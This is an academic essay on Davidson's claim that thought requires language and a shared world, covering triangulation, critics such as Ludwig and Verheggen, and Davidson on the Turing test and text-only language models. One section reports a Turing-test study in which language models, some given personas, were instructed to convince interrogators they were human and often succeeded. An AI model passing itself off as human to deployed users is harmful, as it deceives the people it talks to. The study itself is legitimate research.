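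So far this shows only that anyone who is surprised has the concept. Davidson also claims that no one can have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind. He means that a believer must be able to discover that he was wrong and recognise this as a mistake, not that all thinking is self-conscious. A man can believe there is a coin in his pocket without also believing that he believes it.

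*Thought and Talk* makes the same claim without appealing to surprise. Davidson says there that having a belief requires understanding that one could be mistaken, which in turn requires grasping the difference between true and false belief. Murphy's lecture notes on *Rational Animals* illustrate the idea with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp, so male wasps try to mate with it. According to the notes, a man fooled by a similarly deceptive plant might have a mistaken belief about it, but the wasp has no belief at all and "just does what it does". The wasp is an easy case for Davidson. Malcolm's dog would be a harder one if it gave up on the oak after a minute and sniffed around the maple, because it would then seem to be correcting a mistake.

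### From belief to objective truth

The man who believes he has a coin in his pocket is right only if there is a coin there, and believing it does not make it true. Someone who understands this has the idea of a reality independent of belief. Davidson therefore holds that anyone who has the concept of belief also has the concept of objective truth.

Davidson thinks much successful behaviour doesn't require either concept. An animal may tell colours, tastes, sounds and shapes apart. It may react to new stimuli as it has learned to react to old ones, and change its behaviour in ways that keep it alive or get it more food. He says none of this shows that it can distinguish what it believes from what is the case.

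Communication in language would show this. Suppose Alice tells Bob that there is a coin in his pocket, and Bob disagrees. To disagree, they must be thinking of the same pocket and have the same idea of what would make Alice right. Each must think that they share a world and that the other is wrong about it.

Davidson had explained in 1975 why interpreting speech involves the idea of error. An interpreter learning Smith's language notices that Smith accepts a certain sentence as true when it is raining near him. After enough such cases, she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. If Smith then accepts it under a clear sky, either she has misunderstood the sentence or he has made a mistake. Any workable interpretation has to treat some of the sentences he accepts as false. The concept of belief allows for this difference between what Smith holds true and what is true. Davidson thought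 that people get the concept only from its role in interpretation, and that a creature must therefore belong to a community of speakers to have it.

Davidson's argument explains well why interpreters need the concept of belief. It doesn't show that only interpreters can acquire it, just as sailors' need to know about tides doesn't show that only sailors know about them.

By 1982 Davidson was open about this gap. To complete the argument, he would have to show that a creature can grasp the contrast between belief and truth only if it has the concept of a truth it shares with others. "I confess I do not know how to show this", he writes, though he adds that he has no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept of objective truth. He offers an analogy instead of a proof, comparing the situation to triangulation, in which two creatures locate an object from different positions. He repeatedly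 puts the word "argument" in quotation marks, and in the introduction to the 2001 collection he says that his considerations are nothing like a demonstration.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, concludes from such admissions that Davidson was only a sceptic, who thought that people could never confirm that a creature without language thinks but did not deny that it might. Some of Davidson's remarks fit this reading well. In a later paper that Couto quotes, he describes monkeys that cry out at danger and says he is not arguing that they lack beliefs. Another of Couto's quotations is weaker evidence than it looks. When Davidson wrote in 1975 that he had given "not an argument, but a proposal", he was talking about the idea that beliefs are dispositions to utter sentences, which he was about to set aside in favour of his own argument. Davidson also states his thesis in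 *Rational Animals* as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", so he seems to have believed this stronger claim while knowing that he hadn't proved it.

### Surprise without a belief about a belief

There seems to be something between being startled and having a belief about one's belief, though Davidson's coin example depends on there being nothing. Suppose a man reaches into his pocket expecting a coin, feels only cloth, stops short and searches again. Unlike being startled by a bang, his reaction depends on what he expected to find. But he is reacting to the missing coin, and need not be thinking about his earlier belief.

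Baras and Na'aman's account of surprise in humans gives this some support. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, they argue that a fact is surprising to someone if it is both unexpected and significant to them. The exact number of specks of dust on a desk is unexpected, but it surprises no one because it doesn't matter. Baras and Na'aman are asking when surprise is a fitting reaction, not which creatures are capable of it. Still, they don't mention a belief about a belief in either condition. On their account, the man is surprised by a fact about his pocket, which was unexpected and which matters if he needed the coin for the bus.

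If the man's reaction to the empty pocket counts as surprise, a creature can be surprised without the concept of belief. Davidson could reply that the reaction isn't surprise in his sense, but then he needs another reason to think that every creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. According to Couto, Davidson seems to have dropped surprise in later papers and relied directly on the concept of belief. This avoids the problem but leaves his claim about belief without the example that was supposed to support it.

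### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

The first step of Davidson's argument is that having a belief requires having the concept of belief. A baby can be hungry without the concept of hunger, but a parrot that squawks "I promise" has promised nothing, because making a promise requires some idea of what a promise is. Davidson's first step is true if believing is like promising in this respect rather than like being hungry.

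Belief seems more like promising than like hunger because a belief can be correct or incorrect. But a creature can make a mistake without having the concept of a mistake. A toddler, for example, mispronounces words long before having any idea of mispronunciation. Davidson could answer that adults supply the standard for the toddler, and that nobody supplies one for the dog. His opponent will reply that nobody has to, because if the dog believes that the cat is in the oak and the cat is in the maple, that alone makes the belief wrong.

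The opponent has the stronger argument here, provided that the dog's state has the content that the cat is in the oak. Davidson doubted that it does, because it is unclear whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, and because a belief about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees. He acknowledged that these considerations were not conclusive.

Malcolm distinguished thinking something from having the thought. He held that the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak tree, but doesn't have the thought that it did. As Davidson reports the distinction, a creature thinks something if it is aware of it, and has the thought if it is also aware of being aware of it. Malcolm believed that only having the thought requires language. He and Davidson therefore agree that a creature needs language to have the concept of a thought, but disagree about whether it needs that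 concept to think.

Beisecker (2002), in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk*, finds Davidson's defence of both steps too compressed to be convincing, and Roger Fellows's new arguments for them do not persuade him either. Beisecker also doubts the strategy of giving the concept of belief special importance. Glock is more sympathetic to Davidson's other considerations, but he too is unconvinced that belief requires the concept of belief.

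Part of the disagreement may be about the word "belief". Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argued that the issue is moot and that learning more about animal psychology would not change this, because the dispute is over whether the concept of belief properly applies to animals. Davidson says something similar in reply to the charge that he puts humans at the centre of everything. He says he is merely describing a feature of certain concepts, and that it isn't surprising that human language has many ways of setting humans apart. But if the everyday concept of belief is at issue, the fact that people so readily apply it to dogs counts against him.

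Lurz (1998), in a dissertation also called *Animal Minds*, disputed the claim that the concept of belief requires language. He argued that a creature without language could have beliefs about its own beliefs and those of others, and described a case in which he thought its behaviour would show that it had them. If he is right, Davidson's conclusion doesn't follow even if every believer needs the concept of belief. The coin example raises the same difficulty, because the man learns that he was wrong by emptying his pocket, without anyone telling him. Davidson still has to explain why a creature could not get the idea of a mistake from an experience like this alone, and what another speaker would add.

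## Davidson's argument that objective truth requires a second speaker and a shared world

Davidson thought that another speaker adds a second point of view on the same objects, and that nobody could have the idea of a mistake without that second point of view. He called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of measuring distances. He introduced it as an analogy near the end of *Rational Animals* and developed it in *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), *The Second Person* (1992) and *The Emergence of Thought* (1997), all also in the 2001 collection.

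### The surveyor's baseline

Davidson imagines a man bolted to the earth. The man can tell in which direction a tower lies but not how far away it is, because a tower anywhere along the same line would lie in the same direction. If he could move, he could measure out a baseline, take the angle to the tower from each end and calculate how far the tower is from the baseline:

distance = b × sin α × sin β ÷ sin(α + β)

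Here b is the length of the baseline, and α and β are the angles between it and the two lines of sight. If the baseline is 100 metres long and both angles are 80 degrees, the tower is about 284 metres away.

Davidson says the man bolted to the earth not only can't work out the distance to the tower but could give no content to the question of where it is, even if he dealt successfully with the things around him. Similarly, a creature with only its own point of view might get on well in the world without any idea that things are a certain way regardless of what it thinks. To get this idea, it needs a baseline between itself and another creature, which language provides.

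A surveyor can triangulate alone by walking from one end of the baseline to the other. Davidson says that objectivity takes another sort of triangulation, which requires two creatures, but the surveying analogy gives no reason why one creature couldn't compare its own views from different places and times.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes two arguments that are both called "triangulation". The first is about how a creature could have the concept of objective truth. The second is about what determines which thing a thought is about. Davidson's example of a child learning the word "table" from a teacher can illustrate both.

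### How the child gets the idea of a mistake

A child babbles, and when she happens to make a noise like "table" in front of a table, a teacher rewards her. Eventually she says "table" whenever she sees one, but so far she has only learned to respond to tables. We can say that a sunflower has made a mistake if it turns towards a lamp instead of the sun, but as Davidson points out, nobody supposes that the sunflower can think it has made one.

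The child learns to connect the teacher's reactions with tables, and she connects his with tables too, so when he says "table" she expects to see one. One day he says it and she finds only a packing crate. They have reacted differently to the same object, and Davidson thinks that failed expectations of this kind introduce the possibility of error.

Failed expectations are still not enough to give someone the concept of objective truth. Some monkeys have different cries for snakes, eagles and lions, and when other monkeys hear a cry, they run, hide or climb a tree without having seen the danger. Davidson says in *The Emergence of Thought* that this behaviour can't be due to beliefs. He thinks the child has the concept of objective truth only when she and the teacher can talk about the crate, and each can take the other to be saying something about it that might be false.

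Ludwig sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the concept of error, or of objective truth.
2. A creature has the concept of error only if its experience and behaviour give it room to apply the concept correctly.
3. Only communication with another speaker gives it that room.

It follows that only a creature that has communicated with another has the concept of belief. If believing anything requires that concept, as Davidson held, then only such a creature has beliefs.

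Communication gives the child occasions to apply the concept. When the teacher calls the crate a table, the child, like Davidson's interpreter, must decide whether she has misunderstood the word or he has made a mistake. Ludwig accepts this much. He doubts the second step, because having a concept seems to require only being able to apply it if an occasion arises, even if none ever does. But he thinks a weaker second step would be enough for the argument, and that it fails at the third.

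In his counterexample, a woman on her own sees a man standing on a distant hillside and walks towards him. Two minutes later she sees only a small withered tree where she thought the man was. She also believes that men don't turn into trees and that trees don't take root in minutes, so she can't keep all her beliefs. If she has the concept of belief, she can obviously use it here to conclude that her earlier belief was false. She is doing what the surveyor does when he walks along his baseline.

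Ludwig adds that a second point of view needn't belong to a speaker. Someone who watches Malcolm's dog chase a cat and bark up the wrong tree can contrast where the dog thinks the cat is with where it really is. Davidson would deny that the dog thinks anything, but he can't assume this in an argument meant to show that thought requires language. Both examples seem plausible, and the surveying analogy doesn't rule them out.

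### How "table" comes to be about tables

The other argument starts from what is now called semantic externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on causal and social relations outside the subject. In Davidson's version, the simplest thoughts are about whatever typically causes them. But every thought has many causes. Light bounces off a table, strikes a child's eyes and stimulates her nerve endings, and she says "table". She would also say it if someone stimulated the same nerve endings in the same way when there was no table. The nerve endings are therefore the more reliable cause, and Davidson asks why we shouldn't say that she is responding to them rather than to the table. The chain of causes also runs back beyond the table to the carpenter who made it.

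Besides this question of distance, there is the question of how much of the total cause matters. The child might be responding to the table, its colour, its flat top, or the table together with the floor it stands on. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls the first question the distance problem and the second the aspect problem.

Davidson's solution brings in the teacher:

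1. The child treats tables as alike, since she makes the same noise at each of them.
2. The teacher also finds tables alike.
3. He finds the child's noises alike too, and connects them with the tables.
4. A line from the child towards what she is responding to, and another from the teacher towards what he is responding to, meet at the table.

Different light reaches the child's eyes and the teacher's, and they don't share nerve endings, so the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the table. The teaching works only if the two naturally group things in similar ways. If the child grouped tables with things that seemed unrelated to the teacher, the teacher would never find a pattern to reward.

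Davidson thinks there would be no fact about what a solitary creature is responding to, which is a stronger claim than that an observer might be unable to find it out. He says that such a creature's world could be any size, which means that it has no size.

Here too, the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle react to it and to each other. Davidson thinks this lets us identify the gazelle as what they are reacting to, although they have no concept of a gazelle. To have the concept of a table, the child must know that she and the teacher are responding to the same thing. For that, each must know what the other has in mind, which Davidson thinks is possible only if they communicate. So the second argument also concludes that thought requires language.

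### What agreement does

Davidson denies that his argument makes truth depend on agreement between the child and her teacher. Their similar reactions help to fix what "table" is about, but whether there is a table in the next room depends on what is in that room. As Verheggen puts it, speakers together settle what conditions govern the use of their words, but not when those conditions are met.

In *Three Varieties of Knowledge*, Davidson asks why what people agree on should be true. He answers that the things that regularly cause people's most basic utterances also give those utterances their meaning. If tables usually cause the child and the teacher to say "table", they can't always be wrong about tables. Davidson accepts that any particular belief may be false, but he argues that people's whole picture of the world can't be mistaken, because false beliefs get their content from a large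 background of true ones.

Davidson therefore calls intersubjectivity the root of objectivity. His reason is that intersubjectivity "depends on interaction with the world". Objectivity requires both another speaker and the world. If a teacher's noises matched the child's perfectly but had nothing to do with tables, the child could agree with the teacher without there being anything for her to be right about.

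### The community view that Kripke found in Wittgenstein

Saul Kripke had found a different social view of meaning in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. It responds to the sceptical problem that nothing in a speaker's mind seems to settle which rule she is following when she uses a word, and so nothing settles how she ought to use it next.

Miller (2020), in *Verheggen on Davidson and Kripke on Rule-Following and Meaning*, explains Kripke's response with the example of Smith, who has lived alone all his life and is inclined to say that he means blue by "blue". That inclination is the only ground for saying either that Smith believes he means blue or that he does mean blue, so whatever seems right to him is right. If Smith lives among other people, they can compare his use of "blue" with theirs, and they are entitled to say that he means blue if the two match. On Miller's reading, the match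 only entitles them to say this and doesn't create a fact about what Smith means.

Davidson agrees that the distinction between being right and seeming right needs a social setting, but he doesn't think people have to use words alike. If one of the last two people on earth spoke Sherpa and the other English, they could learn to understand each other while each kept their own language. When Davidson was three, his mother wrote down what he said, and she understood him even though no one else in the family spoke his language. Davidson thinks a speaker goes wrong when he fails to make himself understood as he intended. Speakers usually intend to be understood as others would be using the same words, which is why philosophers have tied meaning so closely to common usage.

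Davidson admits this doesn't prove that a language only one person could understand is impossible, because there might be a way of telling correct from incorrect that needs no other people. In *The Second Person*, he then introduces the example of the child and the table as an entirely different sort of argument. He is also unsure whether Kripke or Wittgenstein held the view he is criticising, and remarks that perhaps nobody did.

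Miller thinks Kripke's and Davidson's positions are closer than they look. On his reading, Kripke's account could allow Smith to mean rectangular by "blue", provided he used the word as the others would if they meant rectangular by it. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, finds this reasonable, though hard to support from Kripke's text. She sees a larger difference in how the two treat agreement. Kripke takes it to be "brute" and doesn't explain how people come to agree, whereas Davidson explains it by their reactions to each other and to the same objects. This seems to be the real advantage of Davidson's view, since if people's uses of words merely matched, it would be unclear what the words were about.

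### Whether a solitary creature can correct itself

Sultanescu (2020), in *Introduction*, notes that most readers have found two separate arguments in Davidson, but Verheggen defends a version that joins them. It is based on the aspect problem. Any set of causes has endless properties in common, so the child herself must take some causes as the same. For this to be more than a whim, she must be able to distinguish causes that are the same from causes that only seem so. She therefore needs the concept of objective truth before "table" can have a definite meaning. According to Verheggen, someone is in a position to have that concept only after disagreeing with another speaker and settling the matter in a way that neither could dictate.

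This gives Verheggen a reply to the case of the man on the hillside. The walker in that case already has definite thoughts about men and trees, but she is asking how a creature that had always been alone could have definite thoughts at all.

Verheggen illustrates the point with a blackberry bush in a 2016 book with Robert Myers, which Ludwig (2020) quotes at length in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. A creature that has always lived alone regularly picks berries from a certain bush and one day finds none. It may be at the same bush, now bare, or it may have taken a wrong turn. Verheggen says that whichever conclusion the creature draws will be correct according to the creature, so it can't distinguish right from wrong objectively. If two people had been picking together and disagreed about the turn, neither could settle the matter just by saying so.

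Ludwig replies that wrong decisions have consequences. If the solitary picker decides that she took a wrong turn, she can go back to the fork and try the other path, and whether there is a bush at the end of it doesn't depend on her decision. Verheggen could say that the picker must still judge for herself whether what she finds there is her old bush. But two pickers would also have to judge this, and they could both be wrong. A companion can make errors easier to find by raising doubts that would never have occurred to the picker, but this doesn't show that she couldn't find any errors alone.

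Ludwig also objects that Verheggen describes the picker as noticing and deciding things, which already requires thought. Verheggen answers that she grants the picker thoughts only for the sake of argument. She then argues that the picker could not have the concept of objective truth, and concludes that the picker had no thoughts. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it depends on the claim that a creature can't hold itself to a standard it has set alone, which the blackberry case doesn't establish.

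A solitary creature also has several senses. It can look at a table repeatedly, walk round it, or touch it while looking at it. The causal chain for touch runs through the fingers and the one for sight through the eyes, and they meet at the table, just as the child's and the teacher's chains do. Verheggen gives up this part of Davidson's case because she thinks that distance is not really a problem, and that we can describe even a solitary creature as reacting to things around it. The whole argument then depends on the aspect problem. Finding where two causal chains meet doesn't solve that problem, because the table's colour, its shape and the table itself are all in the same place.

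### Whether two creatures do better than one

Ludwig doubts that a second creature would solve either problem. Suppose two people watching the television news both cry out. The screen, the signal, the studio and an earthquake on the other side of the world are all causes of both cries. Davidson suggested choosing the nearest shared cause, but that would be the screen or the light in front of it, when the viewers may be crying out at the earthquake. A second creature also wouldn't settle which aspect of a cause a word is about. Whatever regularly makes the child say "table" has many features, and the teacher is looking at something with all the same features.

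Davidson's answer is that the possible causes are narrowed down by what people naturally find similar, among both causes and responses, which is partly a result of evolution. This is surely part of how the teacher understands the child. But Ludwig objects that it brings in facts about the teacher's own psychology, whereas Davidson set out to show how publicly observable facts fix what someone thinks. It also assumes that the child finds the same things similar. That is a safe assumption about another human being, but a creature that could sense magnetic fields might sort the world very differently.

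One could object that Davidson presupposes the thought he wants to explain, since speakers who disagree about a crate already have thoughts about it. He says that he is not trying to build the concept of thought out of simple conditioning, and that he has shown only a necessary condition for it. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular but denies that this is vicious, because it still identifies something speakers must have done to mean anything. This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't show that the condition is necessary, which requires a reason to think that one creature could not do what two can.

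Ludwig presses this point with a thought experiment. By chance, sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island form an exact physical duplicate of an English speaker. The duplicate, Robin, has never met anyone, but she builds a shelter, arranges stones on the beach to spell "HELP", and seems to grumble in English when a blackberry bush is bare. On a second island, another Robin forms, along with Friday, a duplicate of the original speaker's best friend. These two meet and argue about whether they have been to a certain bush before. She remembers a rock like a duck's head, and he remembers one like a rabbit.

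Everything Robin does alone fits the interpretation we would give of a stranded English speaker. Suppose a wildly different interpretation fits equally well, so that nothing settles what she thinks. Ludwig argues that there should then be an equally wild interpretation of Friday, and that both should still fit when Robin and Friday start talking, so the facts about the pair would not settle what they think either.

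Verheggen replies that Ludwig gives Robin a language without explaining how she could have acquired it. She adds that someone who only watched the two castaways could not interpret them either, and would have to join in. She thinks we can understand how speakers fix their meanings only from within, by considering people who already talk to each other. This may be right about how interpreters work, but it makes her case harder to test against Ludwig's. If an outside observer can find no relevant difference between Robin alone and the two castaways, the claim that only the castaways can think needs other support.

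Ludwig suggests a weaker position that would preserve most of what Davidson wanted. If what the solitary Robin does is enough to determine what she thinks, Davidson could still say that a thinker must be able to speak to others and interpret them. He would only have to give up the claim that a thinker must already have done so.

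## Davidson on whether a computer can be judged by its text alone

Davidson wrote about computers in two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). In "Turing's Test" he imagined a machine much like a modern chatbot. It receives typed English, replies in good English and seems to know about the world, and its questioner sees only the text.

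### Turing's game with one player

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The person tries to help her and the computer tries to fool her. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test itself, because someone could reject the time limit or the pass mark and still think conversation is a good test of thought.

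Davidson sympathised with Turing's decision to hide the players from the interrogator. If he learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would still believe that the friend could think. But he found the human competitor a distraction, because tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while, and a machine might think even if anyone could tell it from a person. In his modified test, the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

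Judging whether an object thinks is harder than it sounds when the object is hidden. People can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any of their thoughts, because they can see that the person is human. An interrogator who has only text must work out what the object means by its sentences before she can conclude that it thinks.

### What lies behind the answers

Suppose the object's grammar is right, its answers fit the questions and it seems well informed. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and must come from knowledge of English and of the world. But the knowledge may belong to someone else, such as a person typing the replies from another room. Even if the interrogator learns that the object works on its own, a programmer who knew what "dog" stands for may have done the thinking in advance and given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. In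 that case the interrogator is right to take the answers as meaningful English, but the object means nothing by them.

She can't tell whether this has happened, because she can't see how the object's words connect with things. With a human speaker, she could assume that he learned his words in the usual way, or she could watch what he says as things happen around them both. The test rules out both methods. Davidson therefore objects that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that Turing relied on outward evidence.

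Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, contrasts this with John Searle's objection to the test. Searle imagined sitting in a closed room and following a manual to compose Chinese answers without understanding Chinese. He thought a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's to understand anything. Davidson instead looks for what is missing in the machine's interactions with its surroundings.

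Davidson would bring the object into the open, where it and the interrogator can respond to the same things and to each other, as in triangulation. The object then needs a body that can respond to much of what people notice. He does not settle how closely it must resemble a person, and he suggests that the ability to think comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child.

Nobody writes the rules that connect words in a language model, since training derives them from text. But the people who wrote that text knew what their words stood for, so the worry about the programmer applies to them too. Shanahan similarly says that only the people who ask the questions or provided the training data can see the special relationship some word sequences have to truth.

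Davidson goes slightly too far in saying that the interrogator has no clue to what the object's words mean, because she and the object share the conversation itself. If Alice writes "Burrundi" and asks BOT which word she has misspelt, she can check the answer against the message, which they both have. This gives her some evidence about how BOT uses "misspelt", but none about whether BOT's word "Burundi" is connected with a country.

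### A test that language models have passed

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's game in an experiment first reported in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the person questioned. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one she thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

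Some models received only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, replacing GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human.

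| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | not tested |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human, over the real person, in nearly three games out of four. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have chosen the AI system about half the time. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did better than the 30 per cent that Turing had predicted.

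Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people take such results as a sign of intelligence, others accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and still others deny that they passed. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures how humanlike a system seems. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were that someone was human because he or she didn't know something.

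On Davidson's view, better questions and longer games wouldn't settle whether the models think, because the interrogator would still see only text. Asking about the weather is about as close as she could get to a shared scene, and it was one of the least effective strategies. The researchers had also given the models recent news, a description of the game's interface and, for the games with students, the current psychology class schedule. A model could therefore mention a course that a fellow student would know about, although the researchers, not the model, had connected the course's name with anything on campus. Davidson said an interrogator couldn't rule out this possibility. Before the experiment, Akoğlan had also concluded that even if everyone agreed that a model had passed, the question would stay open until people could observe the model and humans together in a shared world.

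### Cogs and dogs

Davidson thinks bringing the object into the open is still not enough. Suppose the interrogator finds that it says "dog" when there is a dog nearby, just as she does. If it were a person, she could assume he had learned the word from meeting dogs. But a computer may have sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, and Davidson thinks such a computer might know nothing about dogs.

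Davidson borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show why the past matters. A man has never seen or heard of dogs, but he has met plenty of cogs, a different animal that looks exactly like a dog. He calls them "dogs". When he finally meets a real dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because he uses the word to mean cogs. Nothing in his present behaviour reveals the mistake. Davidson concludes that a computer with no experience or memory of dogs can't mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

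The second half of that conclusion goes beyond the example. The man means something definite by "dog" because he has a history with cogs, so the example shows that history can settle which of two animals a word is about. It doesn't show that a speaker with no history of meeting animals means nothing. To show that, Davidson needs his wider argument that causes in a shared world give the simplest thoughts their content.

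A text-only model has processed the word "dog" many times but has never had contact with a dog or a cog, so nothing in its own history with those objects makes the word refer to one rather than the other. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) suggest that the people who wrote its training text might settle what the word refers to.

### What an artefact would need in order to think

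In the second essay, Davidson starts from the fact that a person is a physical object that obeys physical laws. He therefore sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build an object that thinks. He then goes through several features of people to see which are necessary for thought.

Davidson says that an object could think whatever its origin, and that it could be made of silicon, or even of reconstituted orange juice, if the material could do what human tissue does. Size and shape matter only if they make it too hard for the object to communicate its beliefs, feelings and intentions. But an artefact must be able to learn, and it must have a history of learning from causal interactions with the world.

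In Davidson's most striking example, lightning hits a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate seems to remember his past, recognises his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson says that it has no thoughts, because it has not yet had any dealings with the things it seems to talk about. It could presumably come to have thoughts after living among people for a while, since its strange origin is not the problem. Ludwig used a similar duplicate, the castaway Robin, to question whether thought needs such a history.

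An artefact also needs a great many thoughts to have any. Davidson's example is a computer that can report that an Alitalia flight to London departs from Turin at 8:30 every Tuesday morning. A traveller can learn this from the computer, but the computer doesn't know it, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Programmers could add these facts and, in principle, everything else it would need. Until they had added enough, the computer would represent the information without having any beliefs about flights.

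Davidson denies that knowing a computer's whole program would be enough to tell what it believed, because a program specifies which symbols follow from which but not what they stand for. An engineer who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physical make-up but have no idea what it was thinking. To find out, she would have to interpret its behaviour as she would a person's and look for thoughts that made reasonable sense together. If it clearly believed that Honolulu was west of Tahiti, for example, she should hesitate to interpret another of its remarks as meaning that Tahiti was west of Honolulu. Davidson doesn't conclude that a device running a program can't mean anything, only that knowing the program doesn't reveal what the device means.

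### Failing to tell and having nothing to tell

These essays conclude that an interrogator who sees only text can't tell whether an object thinks. They also conclude that an object without the right history has no thoughts. The swamp creature shows the difference between these conclusions, which are easy to confuse. An interrogator who watched it in the open for an hour would naturally conclude that it was thinking, but on Davidson's view she would be wrong because it lacks that history.

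The first conclusion is more secure because it depends only on the premise that the same text could come from objects with very different connections to the world. The second also depends on the much more controversial claim that an object with no past contact with the world has no thoughts at all.

Akoğlan applies only the first to language models, stressing how hard it is to tell whether they think, without inferring that they don't. The second matters more for a text-only model. The interrogator in the modified test doesn't know the object's history, but the developers of a text-only model know that it has received only text. If Davidson is right about history, they can deny, without a better test, that the model has the basic contact with dogs, water or Burundi that thought requires.

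### The dog and the text-only model

Davidson's conditions count against Malcolm's dog, which barks up the wrong tree, because it has no language, even though it interacts with the world. They count against a text-only model for nearly the opposite reason, since it has language but doesn't interact with the world.

| Davidson's condition | The dog | A text-only model in a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
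| Past dealings with the basic things it thinks about | Has chased cats and met trees | Fails, since it has received only text |
| Responses to objects that an observer can also perceive | Barks up the oak | Fails, apart from the text of the conversation |
| Communication in language | Fails | Unclear, since it exchanges sentences but may mean nothing by them |
| Many connected beliefs | Doubtful | Unclear, since it can state many connections |
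| A grasp that beliefs can be false | Fails, on Davidson's view | Unclear, since it can use the word "mistake" |

A modern model does far better than the timetable computer on connected beliefs. It can explain what a flight is, say where Turin is and name the day after Tuesday. It can also disagree with Alice and admit that it was wrong. But if "Turin" and "mistake" mean nothing to the model, admitting a mistake about Turin doesn't show that it understands error. So we can't settle whether it meets the last three conditions without also settling whether its words have content.

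Even the condition about past dealings is somewhat flexible. Davidson says that a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back causally to squid, and many people think about squid without ever having seen one. A model's use of "squid" also traces back to squid, through the people who wrote about them. But Davidson requires more direct contact for the most basic thoughts, and a text-only model has had direct contact only with text.

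Shanahan also starts from how an infant learns language among other speakers in a shared world. But his argument about belief depends mainly on whether a system can now check what it says, whereas Davidson's depends on what it has already encountered. Adding a camera to BOT would therefore make a more immediate difference on Shanahan's view. On Davidson's view, BOT would at first resemble the computer that produces "That's a dog" on cue, though it could begin to acquire a history. The scholar in the windowless library can't go and look at Burundi, but she grew up among people and things and so has the kind of history Davidson requires.

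### Whether missing contact rules out all thought

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that an object can't think about water or Socrates without some causal connection to them, but he holds that an object without such connections could still think. He says a brain in a vat that received the same stimulation as a normal brain could still dream of unicorns, and dreaming is a kind of thinking. It could have the concept of a leg, because that requires knowing what legs do rather than having been in contact with one. It could also be as good at mathematics as the normal brain.

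Kuczynski holds that a brain in a vat could believe that some four-legged creature is chasing another, as long as the belief isn't about any particular creature. A defender of Davidson might reply that even these general thoughts require contact with the world. Kuczynski answers that, if so, intelligence can't be the ability to work with propositions, since a disembodied duplicate of Einstein's brain would surely not be stupid. He leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

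That answer may show that the machine can still be intelligent, but it doesn't show that it has beliefs, because a belief is an attitude to a proposition. The examples of the dream and the leg also assume that the vat brain's states have content, which Davidson would deny, as he does for the swamp creature. Mathematics is a better case against him, because it is hard to say what encounter with an object a solitary mathematician would lack.

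If Kuczynski is right, a text-only model isn't barred from having beliefs about numbers, or perhaps from believing that some countries lie south of others. But "Burundi" and "Rwanda" name particular countries, so by his standard the model would need some causal connection to both before it could believe that one is south of the other.

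## The view that training text connects a model to the world through its authors

Kuczynski's standard requires a causal connection to Burundi, which may be easier to achieve than it sounds. A text-only model has no direct contact with Burundi, but the people who wrote its training text include travellers who crossed the border, surveyors who measured it and officials who argued about where it ran. Alice also learned most of what she knows about Burundi from people like these. If their reports connect her with the country, they might connect a model with it too, and with the community of speakers who wrote them.

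This is probably the best reply to the charge that a text-only model is isolated from the world. On this view, the model does have only text, but that does not isolate it.

### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

People who never met Aristotle can still talk about him. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) describes an older explanation of this, which he credits to John Searle. On this account, speakers associate descriptions with the name "Aristotle", such as "taught Alexander the Great", "came from Stagira" and "wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*", and the name refers to whoever fits enough of them.

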